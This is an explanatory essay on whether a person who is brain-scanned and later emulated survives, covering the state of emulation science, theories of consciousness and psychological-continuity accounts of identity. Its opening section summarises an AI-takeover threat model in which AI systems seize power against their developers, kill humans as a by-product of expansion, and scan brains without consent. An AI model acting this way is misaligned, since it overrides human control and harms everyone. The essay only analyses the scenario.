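# Whether being scanned and later simulated counts as personal survival

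## What happens to someone who is scanned and later simulated?

Mind uploading is a hypothetical process in which a machine scans a person's brain in fine detail and a computer then runs a model of that brain. Nobody has done it to a human being. Philosophers have mostly discussed it as a choice someone might make to replace an ageing biological brain with a digital one, hoping to be the person who wakes up afterwards. Some writers on the dangers of artificial intelligence consider a different case, in which AI systems scan people's brains without asking them. Whether those people would survive depends partly on facts about brains and computers, but mostly on what it takes for a person to continue to exist, which philosophers call the problem of personal identity.

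### The takeover scenario

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes the scenario in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. By "takeover" he means that AI systems which act flagrantly against their developers' intentions, and which no group of humans controls, seize effectively all power. He argues that even if these systems were indifferent to people rather than hostile, people would probably die as a by-product of industrial expansion, because machines building as fast as they could might boil the oceans or take the biosphere apart for energy and material. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned against building superhuman AI, makes a similar argument in an earlier post, *But why would the AI kill us?* He points out that even a machine that spared the biosphere would leave the Earth to freeze if it enclosed the sun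 to collect its energy.

An AI that takes power might want to preserve people because it picked up a faint preference for human survival in training, or because it expects to meet aliens who would trade for humans. Keeping their brains as software would take even fewer resources than keeping living bodies in a shelter (Greenblatt guesses something like a trillionth of the resources the AI would eventually command). In this scenario, human bodies die, and the AI or a later buyer may or may not run the stored brain scans.

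This is guesswork, as Greenblatt says of his own notes. Feeding a few billion people would also take a tiny share of the resources of many galaxies, so an AI that cared enough to save scans would probably care enough to leave the people alive, especially if they made clear that they would much prefer that. The scenario needs an AI that cares about humans, but only very slightly, or one in a great hurry, or a buyer who is content with data.

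Soares accepts that an AI might save people's brain-states and sell them to aliens, but he thinks the story is too specific to deserve a high probability. His main doubt is whether this would rescue anybody in the ordinary sense. In an online reply to Greenblatt, he wrote that he expected most versions to involve a step that most people would call death, and that with backups the traditional concept of death "gets dodgy". He then asked what to make of cases where the AI sells copies of you several times over, where you first run billions of years from now in an alien zoo, or where the aliens distort your mind before they restore you. He called the topic a tangent and did not answer these questions.

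Copying, delay and alteration deserve closer attention because each removes something that ordinary survival has. One person wakes up after a night's sleep, but if five buyers each ran a copy, five people would wake with an equal claim to the same past. A sleeper's brain also stays alive all night, whereas only data would remain of the person between the scan and a first run billions of years later. Finally, people change gradually with age, but a zookeeper running the simulation could change someone's character overnight.

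In the comments under his earlier post, Soares gave another defense of the word "death": people who believe in an afterlife still warn their friends about lethal dangers, and they don't feel obliged to add a caveat about heaven. That seems right about warnings, but it is less helpful on survival, since someone who believes in heaven uses "death" for an event she believes her friend survives. Greenblatt instead counts an upload as a death only if the person would object to it on reflection.

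### Scans, archives, simulations and emulations

A scan is a recording of a brain that is, or is supposed to be, detailed enough to rebuild how that brain works. A scan is called destructive if the brain is destroyed in the process. In *Mind Uploading* (2014), the philosopher David Chalmers describes one version in which technicians freeze the brain, analyse it layer by layer, and record the neurons in each layer and the connections between them, producing a full description of the brain. Neuroscientists already do something close to this to insects. According to International Business Times' *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain*, researchers mapped the nervous system of a male fruit fly by cutting out the brain and part of the nerve cord, slicing them into a very large number of sections, imaging the sections with an electron microscope, and using AI to trace the neurons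 from one section to the next.

A nondestructive scan would leave the biological original alive and well. Chalmers saw no suitable imaging technology on the horizon when he wrote. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) point out in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that the methods doctors now use on living patients, such as functional MRI, cannot pick out single neurons. Whether a scan is destructive matters to philosophers as well as to the patient, because after a nondestructive scan and a first simulation, two people have some claim to be the person who was scanned.

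An archive is a collection of scans that no computer is running. If thinking and feeling require activity, an archive contains neither. People disagree about whether it could still preserve a person, the way a manuscript preserves a novel nobody is reading.

It matters a good deal what kind of simulation the computer runs. In the broad sense, a simulation is any running computer model of a person, however coarse. An emulation is a simulation that reproduces the causal workings of the scanned brain as well as the person's outward behaviour. Zanichelli and colleagues use "simulation" more narrowly, for a model that matches the outputs without necessarily reproducing what produced them. Their example is a language model trained on somebody's diary, which could pick up the diarist's style and opinions. But a diary contains far less information than the brain of the person who wrote it, and people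 with many different brains could have written the same pages. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model would most likely produce a plausible invention. An emulation of the diarist would retrieve the memory, or report that there was none. A buyer who wanted only a convincing likeness might be happy with the diary model, and might not know the difference.

Zanichelli and colleagues' definition of an emulation requires a match "at a chosen level of biophysical detail", but nobody knows which level is enough. They list as unresolved how much glial cells (brain cells other than neurons), particular proteins, and neuromodulators (chemicals that adjust how whole circuits behave) matter. An emulation can also meet their definition and still be inaccurate, since they treat faithfulness as a separate matter of degree. They count a model as "whole brain" once it includes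 90% of the neurons, so an emulation of a human brain could be missing more than eight billion.

### Where brain emulation stands

No laboratory has emulated a human brain or come close. Complete wiring diagrams, or connectomes, exist only for very small animals, chiefly a roundworm with about 300 neurons and the fruit fly. In humans, Zanichelli and colleagues report one mapped cubic millimetre of cortex, less than a millionth of the brain, in which researchers have fully checked 104 of roughly 16,000 cells. A whole human brain mapped at similar resolution would fill two to three billion one-terabyte drives. Recording a brain at work is harder still, and no one has yet captured the activity of more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once, cell by cell, in any species. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems announced that it had connected an emulation of a fruit fly brain, with over 125,000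 neurons, to a virtual body. The brain model was based on work from 2024, and The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body* noted that the company had not released the new work connecting it to the body. Six months later the male fly connectome prompted a series of online stunts with virtual flies playing video games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, found that most of those whose code he could locate did not run the full loop from sensation to movement, and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, published in May 2026, reports that researchers estimate a full fly emulation is three to eight years away and a human one a few decades away.

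Those forecasts assume that human scientists work at roughly their present speed, and the takeover scenario does not. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, think that detailed human emulations may be decades away "if ever", but that advances in AI could bring them sooner. Scanning a whole population would still be an immense job. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate that mapping a single mouse brain with human proofreaders would cost at least $7 billion. None of this shows that human emulation is possible, but today's laboratories are a poor guide to what a system far more capable than their staff could do.

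### Ana

Suppose Ana lives through an AI takeover until machines come to scan her without her consent. They first record her neurons at work while she is alive, because the wiring of a dead brain does not by itself reveal how its cells behaved. Then they sedate her, preserve her brain chemically, slice it, and image every slice. This destroys her brain, and the machines have no use for the rest of her body. Any doctor would certify her dead. The machines archive the scan and do not run it for a time. Later, a computer builds an emulation from it and runs that emulation once, unaltered. The woman who wakes up remembers Ana's childhood, has her temper and her half-finished plans, and takes it for granted that she is Ana.

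Chalmers calls this a delayed destructive upload. The case favors survival because it assumes that the scan captures everything that matters, that only one copy ever runs, and that nobody edits Ana. Soares's three questions each make the case less favorable, by adding copies, lengthening the delay or tampering with the mind. If Ana does not survive even under the favorable assumptions, it is hard to see how someone with a partial or doctored scan could.

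An emulation's claim to be Ana would not settle whether she had survived. If it reproduced the workings of Ana's brain, it would say "I am Ana" because her brain would have produced those words in the same circumstances. It would say this whether it was Ana or a new person who had started life with Ana's memories.

### Exactly alike, or one and the same

Two neighbours can be said to drive the same car because each owns a blue hatchback of the same make and year, or because they share a single vehicle. Philosophers call the first relation qualitative identity, or exact likeness, and the second numerical identity, or being one and the same thing. Likeness, however exact, does not make two things numerically identical.

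Chalmers imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule, with the same brain organisation and the same conscious states. They are still two people, and either could die while the other survived. Having the same organisation is therefore not enough to make someone the same person, so the accuracy of Ana's emulation does not by itself show that the emulation is Ana.

The twin case may not count against Ana's survival, because the twin did not get his mind from Chalmers and would have had it even if Chalmers had never lived. The emulation has Ana's memories because Ana had them and the scan recorded them. Theories that base survival on psychology usually require a causal link like this, so their supporters can agree with Chalmers about the twin and still hold that Ana wakes up in the computer. Those who think a person survives only while the organism is alive or the brain is intact will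 say that the link makes no difference and that the scanning killed her. Chalmers calls the first attitude to uploading optimistic and the second pessimistic.

### What there is to settle

Chalmers divides the question "will I survive?" into whether the upload would be conscious and whether it would be me. The upload is conscious if there is something it is like to be it, meaning that it feels things and does not merely behave as though it did. If it is not conscious, then arguably nobody wakes up, and the question of who that person is does not arise. Even if it is conscious, it may not be me, because a twin is also conscious but is somebody else.

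Suppose the emulation is conscious but is not Ana. Most people would take that as bad news for Ana. The philosopher Derek Parfit, whose best-known example is a teletransporter that destroys a traveller and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere, thought they would be overrating identity. In his view, what we have reason to care about in our own survival is a set of psychological ties that could hold between Ana and the emulation even if they were two different people. If he is right, Ana might have lost much less than people ordinarily lose when they die, even if the emulation is not her.

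Knowing whether each scanned person survives would not settle whether humanity does. Someone might believe that every scanned person survives as an emulation but that humanity has ended, because human beings are living organisms and none would be left. One could also believe that none of them survived but that humanity continued in the minds that came after them, much as it continues today although everyone alive in 1850 is dead.

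## Would the simulated person be conscious?

Suppose the emulation behaves exactly as Ana would have behaved but has no conscious experience. Talking to it could comfort her sister, but Ana would gain nothing. On most views, she would not have survived in any way worth having, however well the machines preserved her memories. Chalmers thinks an unconscious upload would at best let him exist as a zombie, which in philosophy means something that behaves like a person but feels nothing. Animalists don't need to settle whether the emulation is conscious, because they hold that Ana was a living organism and ended when that organism died.

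No instrument detects consciousness, and a full physical description does not seem to reveal it either. Chalmers illustrates this with Frank Jackson's character Mary, a neuroscientist in a black-and-white room who knows every physical fact about colour vision but doesn't know what it is like to see red. Similarly, an engineer who could inspect every variable in Ana's emulation could predict what it would say next but still not know whether it felt anything. Mary can leave her room and see red for herself, but the engineer can't have the emulation's experiences, if it has any, so the answer has to come from arguments about what sort of thing can be conscious.

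### Functionalism

Functionalism is the view that mental states depend on causal organisation and not on the material that realises it. On this view, pain is roughly whatever state is caused by bodily damage and causes wincing, complaints and a wish for it to stop. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) describes a system's organisation by listing its components, the states each component can be in, and the rules by which each component's next state depends on the earlier states of the others and on outside inputs. Both neurons and silicon chips could satisfy such a description. Two systems that satisfy the same description and are in matching states are functional isomorphs, or functional duplicates. The description must also be detailed enough to determine everything the system is disposed to do. For the brain, Chalmers thinks a list of neurons would probably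 be detailed enough, with glial cells added if they turn out to matter.

On this view, a sufficiently faithful emulation is conscious if Ana was. Applying this to an emulation on an ordinary digital computer requires a narrower claim, computational functionalism, which holds that the organisation that matters is a computation, so any machine that carries it out is conscious. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, the best-known current critic of this claim, calls it widely accepted in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*. However, a reply on Meditations on Digital Minds notes that only about a third of the philosophers who answered a large survey in 2020 accepted functionalism of any kind.

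Opponents of the view that the right organisation is enough for consciousness have often described absurd systems with that organisation. Ned Block imagined the population of China organised to work like a brain, and John Searle imagined water pipes doing the same. It seems ridiculous that the pipes would feel anything, but Chalmers replies that it seems just as ridiculous that a hundred billion cells should, and they do. We have no idea how either silicon or neurons could be conscious. This leaves each side with its intuitions, so he instead supposes that the sceptic is right and works out what follows.

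### Replacing a brain one cell at a time

Chalmers imagines himself at a basketball game with a throbbing headache, surrounded by shouting fans and bright red and yellow uniforms. Surgeons replace his neurons one at a time with silicon chips until no neurons remain. Each chip takes in and sends out the same signals as the neuron it replaced, so he keeps cheering and complaining about his head throughout. If silicon can't be conscious, he no longer feels anything by the end of the process.

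If his experience disappeared all at once, there would have to be one neuron whose replacement ended it, and a surgeon could switch his whole experience of the game on and off by switching between that neuron and its chip. Chalmers asks sceptics who accept this what would happen if the surgeon replaced the parts of that neuron one by one. They would end up claiming that a few molecules make the difference between a full mental life and none, though no known fundamental law of nature has such a sudden jump.

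Perhaps instead his experience fades gradually. Chalmers calls the man halfway through the process Joe. Joe sees pale pink where he once saw bright red, hears the crowd as a distant rumble, and feels his headache as only a twinge. But his functional organisation hasn't changed, so he still exclaims over the bright uniforms and may grumble about the noise. He is rational and paying attention, yet he is wrong about nearly everything he feels. People do lose experience gradually when they fall asleep, but their behaviour changes too, and they don't usually insist that they are wide awake.

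Chalmers finds it so implausible that Joe's experience could fade without his noticing, as chips replace his neurons, that he thinks experience most likely stays the same. On this view, a man whose neurons have all been replaced enjoys the game as much as he did before. Chalmers doesn't call this a proof. A sceptic can still accept that experience fades, as in Joe's case, or that it suddenly disappears, but Chalmers argues that either option is harder to accept than the sceptic expected.

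Searle describes the middle stages differently. In his version the patient realises he is going blind and wants to cry out, but he hears his own voice, outside his control, telling the doctors that he sees a red object. This patient at least has true beliefs about himself. Chalmers answers that nothing in the patient's brain could account for the panic, because his remaining neurons are doing just what they would have done without the replacement, and a thought as dramatic as "I'm going blind" ought to change some process in the brain.

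According to Seth, Block objects that Chalmers's argument begs the question. If experience depends on the material, then Joe's experience does change as the chips go in, and nothing guarantees that he will notice. Some real patients deny that they are blind. Chalmers says that their reasoning is damaged and Joe's isn't. That distinction is fair, but how much it matters depends on how well healthy people judge their own experience. Anyone who already distrusts introspection will find Joe's case less shocking than Chalmers does.

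Seth also gives practical reasons to doubt that anyone could build the chips. Nitric oxide, which neurons use as a signal, drifts freely through cell membranes, so a replacement would have to detect it at an unmanageable number of places. Some neurons fire partly to protect themselves from a build-up of harmful chemicals, which ties their signalling to their own upkeep. Chalmers can correctly reply that if silicon can't do what neurons do, then there is no silicon duplicate, and his principle about duplicates is unaffected. But this doesn't help Ana, because the principle, as Mogensen notes in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, is compatible with laws of nature under which only neurons, glia and the like can realise the organisation that consciousness requires. An emulation might be able to model the drifting gas in software, and part of the problem would then be the amount of computing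 power needed. But if some of what neurons do can't be computed at all, more power won't be enough.

### Would it feel the same?

If Chalmers is right about Joe, the silicon man feels something, but Joe's case doesn't settle what he feels. He might experience blue whenever he looks at a red uniform, and call it red. Someone with shifted colours could still be right about every contrast and intensity, so he wouldn't be out of touch with his own experience in the way Joe is.

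Chalmers therefore needs a further argument. A series of partly replaced brains connects a man who sees red to a silicon duplicate who sees blue. If each step replaces a tenth of the brain, two neighbours somewhere in the series must have noticeably different experiences, because ten unnoticeable steps can't add up to the difference between red and blue. Suppose we put a copy of the silicon circuit that distinguishes those two neighbours into the first one's head as a backup, with a switch. Flipping the switch changes his experience of the apple on his desk from red to blue, and flipping it again changes it back. He notices nothing, even while staring at the apple, because his brain's functional organisation is the same either way. Chalmers calls these changing experiences "dancing qualia" (qualia are the felt qualities of experience), and he thinks they are far harder to accept than Joe's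 case.

Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, accepts that dancing qualia, experiences that change without the person noticing, are possible. He argues that it isn't absurd for introspection to miss a real change if the front of the brain receives exactly the same signals from the back as it did before the switch. Chalmers's paper partly answers this. The molecules in everybody's neurons change all the time while the neurons go on doing the same job. If the colours we experience depended on details like that, they might be changing now. Most people reject that idea because they think they would notice, but Schwitzgebel's objection removes that reason.

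If both arguments work, consciousness is what Chalmers calls an organisational invariant, meaning that anything with the same causal organisation has the same experiences. Being a computer is also an organisational invariant, so "a simulated computer is a computer", whereas a simulated rainstorm isn't wet because wetness depends on more than causal organisation. A good enough simulation of a conscious brain would then have the same experiences as the brain.

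Even so, the man with silicon neurons has billions of separate chips wired together like neurons, while Ana's emulation would probably run on ordinary processors that work through her simulated neurons in batches and keep the results in memory. Chalmers extends the argument to cases like hers by imagining the neurons replaced with tiny people, each of whom follows one neuron's rules. The tiny people then take over one another's tasks and keep written records, until a single one does all the work. He thinks the experiences would survive even this, provided the causal organisation does, if only among marks on paper, though they wouldn't belong to the tiny person. This is much harder to believe than the case of the chips, but the argument needs a step like it to cover an emulation on an ordinary computer.

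### Storms and freezing

Searle argued that running a program is not enough to produce a mind. A computer model of a rainstorm leaves everyone dry, so he saw no reason to expect a computer model of a brain to feel anything. Chalmers expects simulation to preserve only organisational invariants, the properties that depend solely on a system's pattern of causal organisation. Wetness is not one of these, but adding is, so a laptop simulating an old pocket calculator does add. The rainstorm comparison therefore counts against a simulated person being conscious only if consciousness is more like wetness than like adding.

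Defenders of simulated minds sometimes say that simulated rain would feel wet to a simulated person standing in it. The physicist Sean Carroll put a version of this to Block on his podcast in January 2026. Seth rejects the reply because, as he rightly points out, it assumes that the simulated person feels something. Block preferred to compare freezing with reasoning. Hardware could carry out the computations involved in freezing without turning any liquid into a crystalline solid, but a machine that carried out the computations involved in reasoning would arguably be reasoning. Block said "we just don't know" whether consciousness is more like reasoning or freezing in this respect.

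### Does consciousness need a living thing?

Seth thinks consciousness probably depends on being alive, though perhaps not all living things are conscious. He calls this view biological naturalism. His case starts with predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory signals and corrects its predictions, so that what we see is its best guess about what is out there. The brain also predicts the condition of the body, mainly to control it. These predictions help keep things like blood pressure within the limits that keep us alive, and Seth suggests that emotions and moods depend on predictions of this kind. Each neuron also maintains itself, rebuilding its own parts and preserving its boundary with its surroundings, which computers don't do. Seth concludes that a brain's processes may not be clearly separable from the material that carries them out. He allows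 that living things need not contain carbon, and that his case "may well be wrong in the details, or wrong altogether".

An emulation of Ana might well include her metabolism. It would hold numbers for the sugar and oxygen in her blood, but no actual sugar or oxygen. The computer would keep running whatever those numbers were, even if the simulated Ana's blood pressure fell to zero. Seth sees this as a reason to doubt that the simulated Ana would be conscious.

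*Can artificial systems become conscious?*, a 2026 paper, replies that a physical difference between a simulated process and a biological one doesn't show that biology is necessary, because the two may still perform a similar function. In *In Search of a Biological Crux for AI Consciousness*, Saad asks what a biological theory would have to claim to settle the matter. Many close links between consciousness and biology would not settle it. The most important link is what he calls the biological requirement, which is roughly that in our world, having experiences requires having biological states. Much of Seth's evidence would fit a weaker claim. If emotions evolved to help an animal regulate its body, that explains why animals have them, but it doesn't follow that nothing else could. Seth himself separates the claim that we can understand human consciousness only in light of our being alive,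 which he finds easiest to defend, from the claim that consciousness depends on its living material. Only the claim about material would rule out Ana's emulation.

In "Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?", published in 2026, Block argues that consciousness might depend on the mechanisms underneath the brain's computations. He distinguishes a role, which is a pattern of causes and effects, from its realizer, which is whatever fills the role. Electrical relays can add, and so can gears and pulleys. The choice of realizer makes no difference to adding, but he suggests it might make a difference to consciousness. Neurons fire by means of ions such as potassium and calcium. Block doesn't think the material itself matters, and he is open to the idea that something with different ions but similar mechanisms could be conscious. A processor updating numbers that stand for ions presumably has no such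 mechanism. He told Carroll that he finds this view and computational functionalism equally plausible, and that he doesn't have strong evidence for his own view.

SelfAwarePatterns' *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025) shows where the dispute may go next. A functionalist can say that Block's realizers are themselves doing computations one level down. Block accepts that people will argue about this, but answers that anyone who keeps going down eventually reaches something that isn't computational. If functionalism is true but the relevant organisation lies at the level of ion channels, the machines can fix a poor emulation of Ana by adding detail, provided that their scan recorded it. If Block's alternative is true, no amount of detail in the program will help. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2023), who also thinks nervous systems are special, concludes that even an artificial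 system that was as good a candidate for consciousness as a fly would need different hardware.

In *The myth of mind uploading* (2026), published by Flux, the biologist Johannes Jaeger puts the probability of uploading ever working at "basically zero". He mainly accuses its supporters of an abstraction fallacy, in which they mistake a model for the thing it represents. Uploading assumes that a mind is a pattern of rules that can be separated from the continuous tangle of cells, chemistry and electricity in a body, and he regards this as a dogma that no experiment could test. He traces the idea of neuron replacement back to the Ship of Theseus, whose planks the Athenians replaced one by one. Replacement works for a ship, he says, because planks are separate parts with definite shapes, and a new plank does the same job as an old one.

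Jaeger has a point that the replacement argument needs parts a surgeon can swap one at a time, and a neuron that leaks gas into its neighbours is hard to treat as a separate part. But Chalmers can draw the boundaries elsewhere, since he counts anything that affects the processing as another component to replace. The objection that an emulation is only a map of the brain is weaker. An emulation is also a working machine, and calling it a mere map assumes that it lacks whatever makes a brain conscious. No experiment could establish computational functionalism, but it is also hard to think of one that would establish the claim in the essay's subtitle, "Minds are what bodies do".

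### The same program on two machines

Meditations on Digital Minds points out, against Seth, that someone can doubt that a program is enough for consciousness without holding that only living things can be conscious. Integrated information theory (IIT) is an example. Its supporters say that an experience is identical to a certain kind of cause-and-effect structure in a physical system. The structure has to be integrated, which means roughly that its parts affect one another so that it can't be divided without losing something. On this theory, there is consciousness wherever integration reaches a maximum, and a network in which signals only run forwards has none. According to Seth's summary of the theory, a network with the right physical feedback connections has some consciousness, whatever it is made of.

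Ana's brain is full of feedback, and so is her emulation, in the sense that the program's model of one neuron affects its model of another, which affects the first in return. But according to integrated information theory (IIT), consciousness depends on the physical links between pieces of hardware. On an ordinary computer, a processor fetches the stored numbers for some neurons, calculates their next states and writes the results back. Two simulated neurons that excite each other may be two entries in memory with no direct physical effect on each other, and the same circuits would fetch and write in much the same way if the computer were calculating a payroll. So if IIT is right, the emulation could match Ana's brain step for step and have little or none of her experience.

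Brain-like, or neuromorphic, hardware might be different. Its physical components signal to one another somewhat as neurons do, so it could have physical feedback loops where Ana's brain had them. Seth, citing a 2024 analysis by Findlay and colleagues, says that on IIT artificial consciousness is possible only in systems with the right kind of internal causal structure. Ana had no say in the scan and would have none in the choice of hardware. On this view, her simulation might be conscious on a neuromorphic machine but not on an ordinary one, even if it said the same things on both.

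Supporters of IIT would therefore start to disagree with Chalmers somewhere between the separate chips and the single tiny person with his written records. They would have to accept that someone like Joe could exist, because as the tiny people double up, the physical integration presumably decreases while the reports of bright red uniforms stay the same.

Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, hold that sufficiently faithful emulations of human brains would be conscious, and they reject IIT for a related reason. They think a plausible theory should help explain why people have the concept of consciousness and talk about it, and how their beliefs about consciousness are connected to consciousness itself. IIT allows a system to have a great deal of consciousness or hardly any, regardless of whether it has the psychological abilities that usually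 go with it. Seth and Block face the same difficulty. If an emulation complains of pain without feeling any, we can ask what Ana's pain contributed to her complaints. They could answer that her pain did cause them, and that something else plays the same role in the emulation, much as relays can replace gears. This answer is coherent, but it implies that the emulation's complaints give us no evidence about pain.

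### What the emulation would say

If asked whether it was conscious, an accurate emulation of Ana would say yes, for the same reason it would say it was Ana, which is that it would answer as she would. Chalmers and Seth disagree about whether the emulation would feel anything, but both should expect this answer, so hearing it can't help anyone choose between their views. The answer does test the accuracy of the copy. If the emulation reported feeling nothing, something must have gone wrong with the scan or the model, because Ana would never have said that. A language model trained on Ana's diary might also claim to be conscious, and its claim would be even weaker evidence of consciousness.

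Chalmers makes the same point about his switch. In principle someone could install the circuit in his head and flip the switch, but there would be little reason to, because everyone knows he would report that the apple had stayed red throughout. He would also come away more convinced of his theory.

Other people's reports of being conscious look more trustworthy than an emulation's because other people share our kind of brain as well as its organisation. An emulation shares only the organisation, and whether that is enough is in dispute. Joe's reports are harder to assess because his brain is partly made of chips. A commentary on downes.ca points out that the sceptics Chalmers wants to persuade don't trust what the complete silicon duplicate says about itself, and asks why anyone should trust half-replaced people more. People may be good judges of their experience in normal circumstances,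 but having parts of one's brain swapped for chips isn't normal. This is a serious problem for Chalmers's argument, which depends on Joe being very unlikely to be wrong about himself. Chalmers's best reply is that Joe, unlike the duplicate, is by everyone's account conscious and thinking clearly.

People might well stop worrying about whether a simulated person is conscious. Chalmers predicts that once friends and relatives have had part of their brains replaced and carry on as usual, few people will seriously believe they have lost consciousness. Seth expects people to find the impression of consciousness in machines irresistible, and he compares it to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines still look unequal after you have measured them. Both could be right, in which case Ana's sister would be convinced that the emulation was conscious whether or not it was. Asking the emulation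 wouldn't help her, because although it presumably knows it is conscious if it is, it would say the same things if it weren't.

### If its experience is not like Ana's

The emulation could also be conscious but experience things differently from Ana. Some differences of this kind might be harmless, and might already exist between people. Block described a possible example to Carroll, called pseudonormal colour vision. The eye has three kinds of colour receptor, and the two mainly responsible for red and green normally contain different pigments. One inherited form of colour blindness puts the first pigment in both kinds, and another puts the second pigment in both. People who inherit both defects should have the two pigments swapped. On certain assumptions about the wiring behind the eye, things that look red to everybody else look green to them, and they don't know it. If the emulation saw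 colours this way, Ana would have woken up with an odd condition that some people may have had from birth. It would be strange to call that death, particularly for anyone who thinks survival depends on memory and character, which the swap doesn't change.

If the dancing qualia argument succeeds, it rules out a duplicate whose colours are swapped, along with every other difference in experience large enough to notice. Chalmers admits that the argument doesn't cover a duplicate that runs much faster or slower than the original, because circuits can't be swapped between systems running at very different speeds. This matters for emulations, which needn't run at the speed of a brain. Chalmers thinks it would be arbitrary for a mere change of speed to alter the colours, and Bostrom and Shulman hold that running the same computation in half the time produces the same experience. Both views rest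 only on plausibility. Those who reject the dancing qualia argument altogether, as Schwitzgebel does, have to take much larger differences in experience seriously.

An emulation in Joe's condition would talk about Ana's daughter with all of Ana's warmth but feel very little of it. Ana might count as having survived, but she would have lost most of what she wanted from surviving. An emulation could also feel agony where Ana had felt mild discomfort. It would still report mild discomfort, and nobody would know to switch it off.

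## Is the simulation the same person because it has the same memories and character?

The woman who wakes in the computer believes she is Ana because she remembers Ana's life and has Ana's temper and plans. Some philosophers think these links would also make her Ana. On their view, a later person is the same as an earlier one if enough memories, intentions and character traits connect the two in the right way. The classic source for this idea is John Locke.

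### Locke and the forgetful general

In *An essay concerning human understanding*, Locke defines a person as a thinking being that can "consider itself as itself" at different times and places. People do this by being conscious of what they have thought and done, so Locke says that a person's identity reaches as far back as that consciousness does. He distinguishes the person from the "man", the human animal, whose living body lasts while its matter changes. He thinks a person can remain the same through a change of body, just as through a change of clothes. If a prince's soul entered a cobbler's body and brought the prince's memories with it, Locke thinks everyone would see that this was the same person as the prince, accountable for what the prince had done, though to the neighbours he would still be the same man, the cobbler.

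In Locke's terms, the human animal died when the machines sliced up Ana's brain, but the person may be alive in the computer. Locke had the resurrection of the dead in mind, and he admitted that he didn't know whether one thinking substance could pass its consciousness to another.

Locke's rule leads to a contradiction because people forget things. In *Memory*, one of his essays of 1785, Reid imagines a schoolboy who is flogged for robbing an orchard, grows up to be an officer who captures an enemy flag, and late in life becomes a general. The officer remembered the flogging when he took the flag. The general remembers taking the flag but has completely forgotten the flogging. By Locke's rule, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, so the general must be the boy. But the general can't remember anything the boy did, so by the same rule he isn't the boy.

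Jonathan Bennett, who edited a modern version of Reid's essay, thinks Reid's objection is uncharitable. Locke may have meant only that memory is enough to make someone the same person, and left readers to infer by ordinary logic that the general is the boy. This reading is generous, since Locke also says that the self owns past actions as far as its consciousness reaches "and no further". Whatever Locke meant, his theory is easy to repair. The general doesn't need to remember the flogging if he remembers a time when he remembered it. Parfit (1973) describes the simplest chain of this kind, in which somebody can't remember a distant day but on every day since then has remembered the day before.

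### Connectedness and continuity

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, gives the repaired theory its standard form. He begins with direct connections, which hold between an experience and a later memory of it, between an intention and the act that carries it out, and whenever a belief, desire or other psychological feature persists. He includes character because people care about more than memory. He says he would rather have amnesia than surgery that left him with a very different and obnoxious character.

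Psychological connectedness consists of direct connections like these, and it comes in degrees. A person today might have several thousand connections to a person yesterday, or just one. Parfit calls connectedness strong when a person today has at least half as many connections to a person yesterday as almost everybody in real life keeps from day to day. For example, if nearly everyone had at least 4,000 connections from each day to the next, strong connectedness would require at least 2,000. He concedes that no precise threshold would be plausible, but he considers half clearly enough.

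Strong connectedness can't be what makes someone the same person, as Reid's example of the general shows. On the day before the scan, Ana was strongly connected to Ana a day earlier, and so on back through each earlier day. She had far fewer than half as many links to Ana twenty years earlier as to Ana the day before, yet she was the same person all along. Parfit therefore uses psychological continuity, which he defines as overlapping chains of strong connectedness. These chains can extend over any number of days.

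Under Parfit's Psychological Criterion, someone today is the same person as someone in the past if and only if the two are psychologically continuous, the continuity has the right kind of cause, and no different person is also continuous with the one in the past. He adds that being the same person consists in nothing more than facts like these. Relation R is his name for psychological connectedness, continuity or both, with the right kind of cause. The third condition is there because memories could pass to several people at once, and Reid had already objected that on Locke's theory "two or twenty intelligent beings may be the same person". Only one emulation of Ana ever runs, so she meets this condition.

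Continuity is easy to check. If the scan is complete, the emulation wakes with practically every memory, intention and habit that Ana had when the machines sedated her, which is far more than half and at least as many as she would have kept through an ordinary night.

### The teletransporter

Parfit's best-known story has almost the same structure as Ana's. A traveller steps into a cubicle on Earth and presses a button. A scanner destroys his brain and body while recording the exact state of every cell, and a radio message carries the record to Mars in three minutes. A second machine there builds a brain and body exactly like his out of new matter. About an hour after the traveller presses the button, a man wakes up on Mars with the traveller's memories and even the cut he got while shaving that morning. Parfit calls this man the Replica.

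Some readers think the machine is just the fastest way to travel to Mars. Others think the traveller dies on Earth and the machine creates someone exactly like him on Mars. The traveller hesitates before he presses the button, then remembers his wife grinning at his nerves over breakfast. She has made the trip many times and seems fine. This is poor evidence that she survived, because a replica with her memories and character would have grinned too.

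The Replica is psychologically continuous with the traveller, and in the simple version, where the scanner leaves no one behind on Earth, nobody else is. Whether he is the traveller therefore depends on whether a scanner, a radio message and a machine on Mars are the right kind of cause of that continuity. Ana's case differs in that she didn't press the button, her record stayed in an archive, and the result was a running program instead of a body. The Psychological Criterion doesn't require consent or a biological body. It does require the program to have memories and intentions in the full sense, and an opponent of functionalism would deny that it has them.

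### Butler's complaint and quasi-memory

In *The Analogy of Religion, Natural and Revealed* (1736), Butler objected that consciousness of being the same person "presupposes, and therefore cannot constitute, personal identity", just as knowing something presupposes that it is true and so can't make it true. Memory presupposes identity in the same way, because people can remember only their own experiences. If a woman vividly seems to remember Ana's wedding, we have to know whether she is Ana before we can say whether she remembers it or is deluded, so we can't use the memory to show that she is Ana.

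Reid similarly says that memory is our evidence for who we are, and that it would be absurd to think memory makes us who we are. He compares this to supposing that his belief in the creation of the world had created it. Speaks (2006), in *Thomas Reid on personal identity*, suggests developing this thought into the same charge of circularity.

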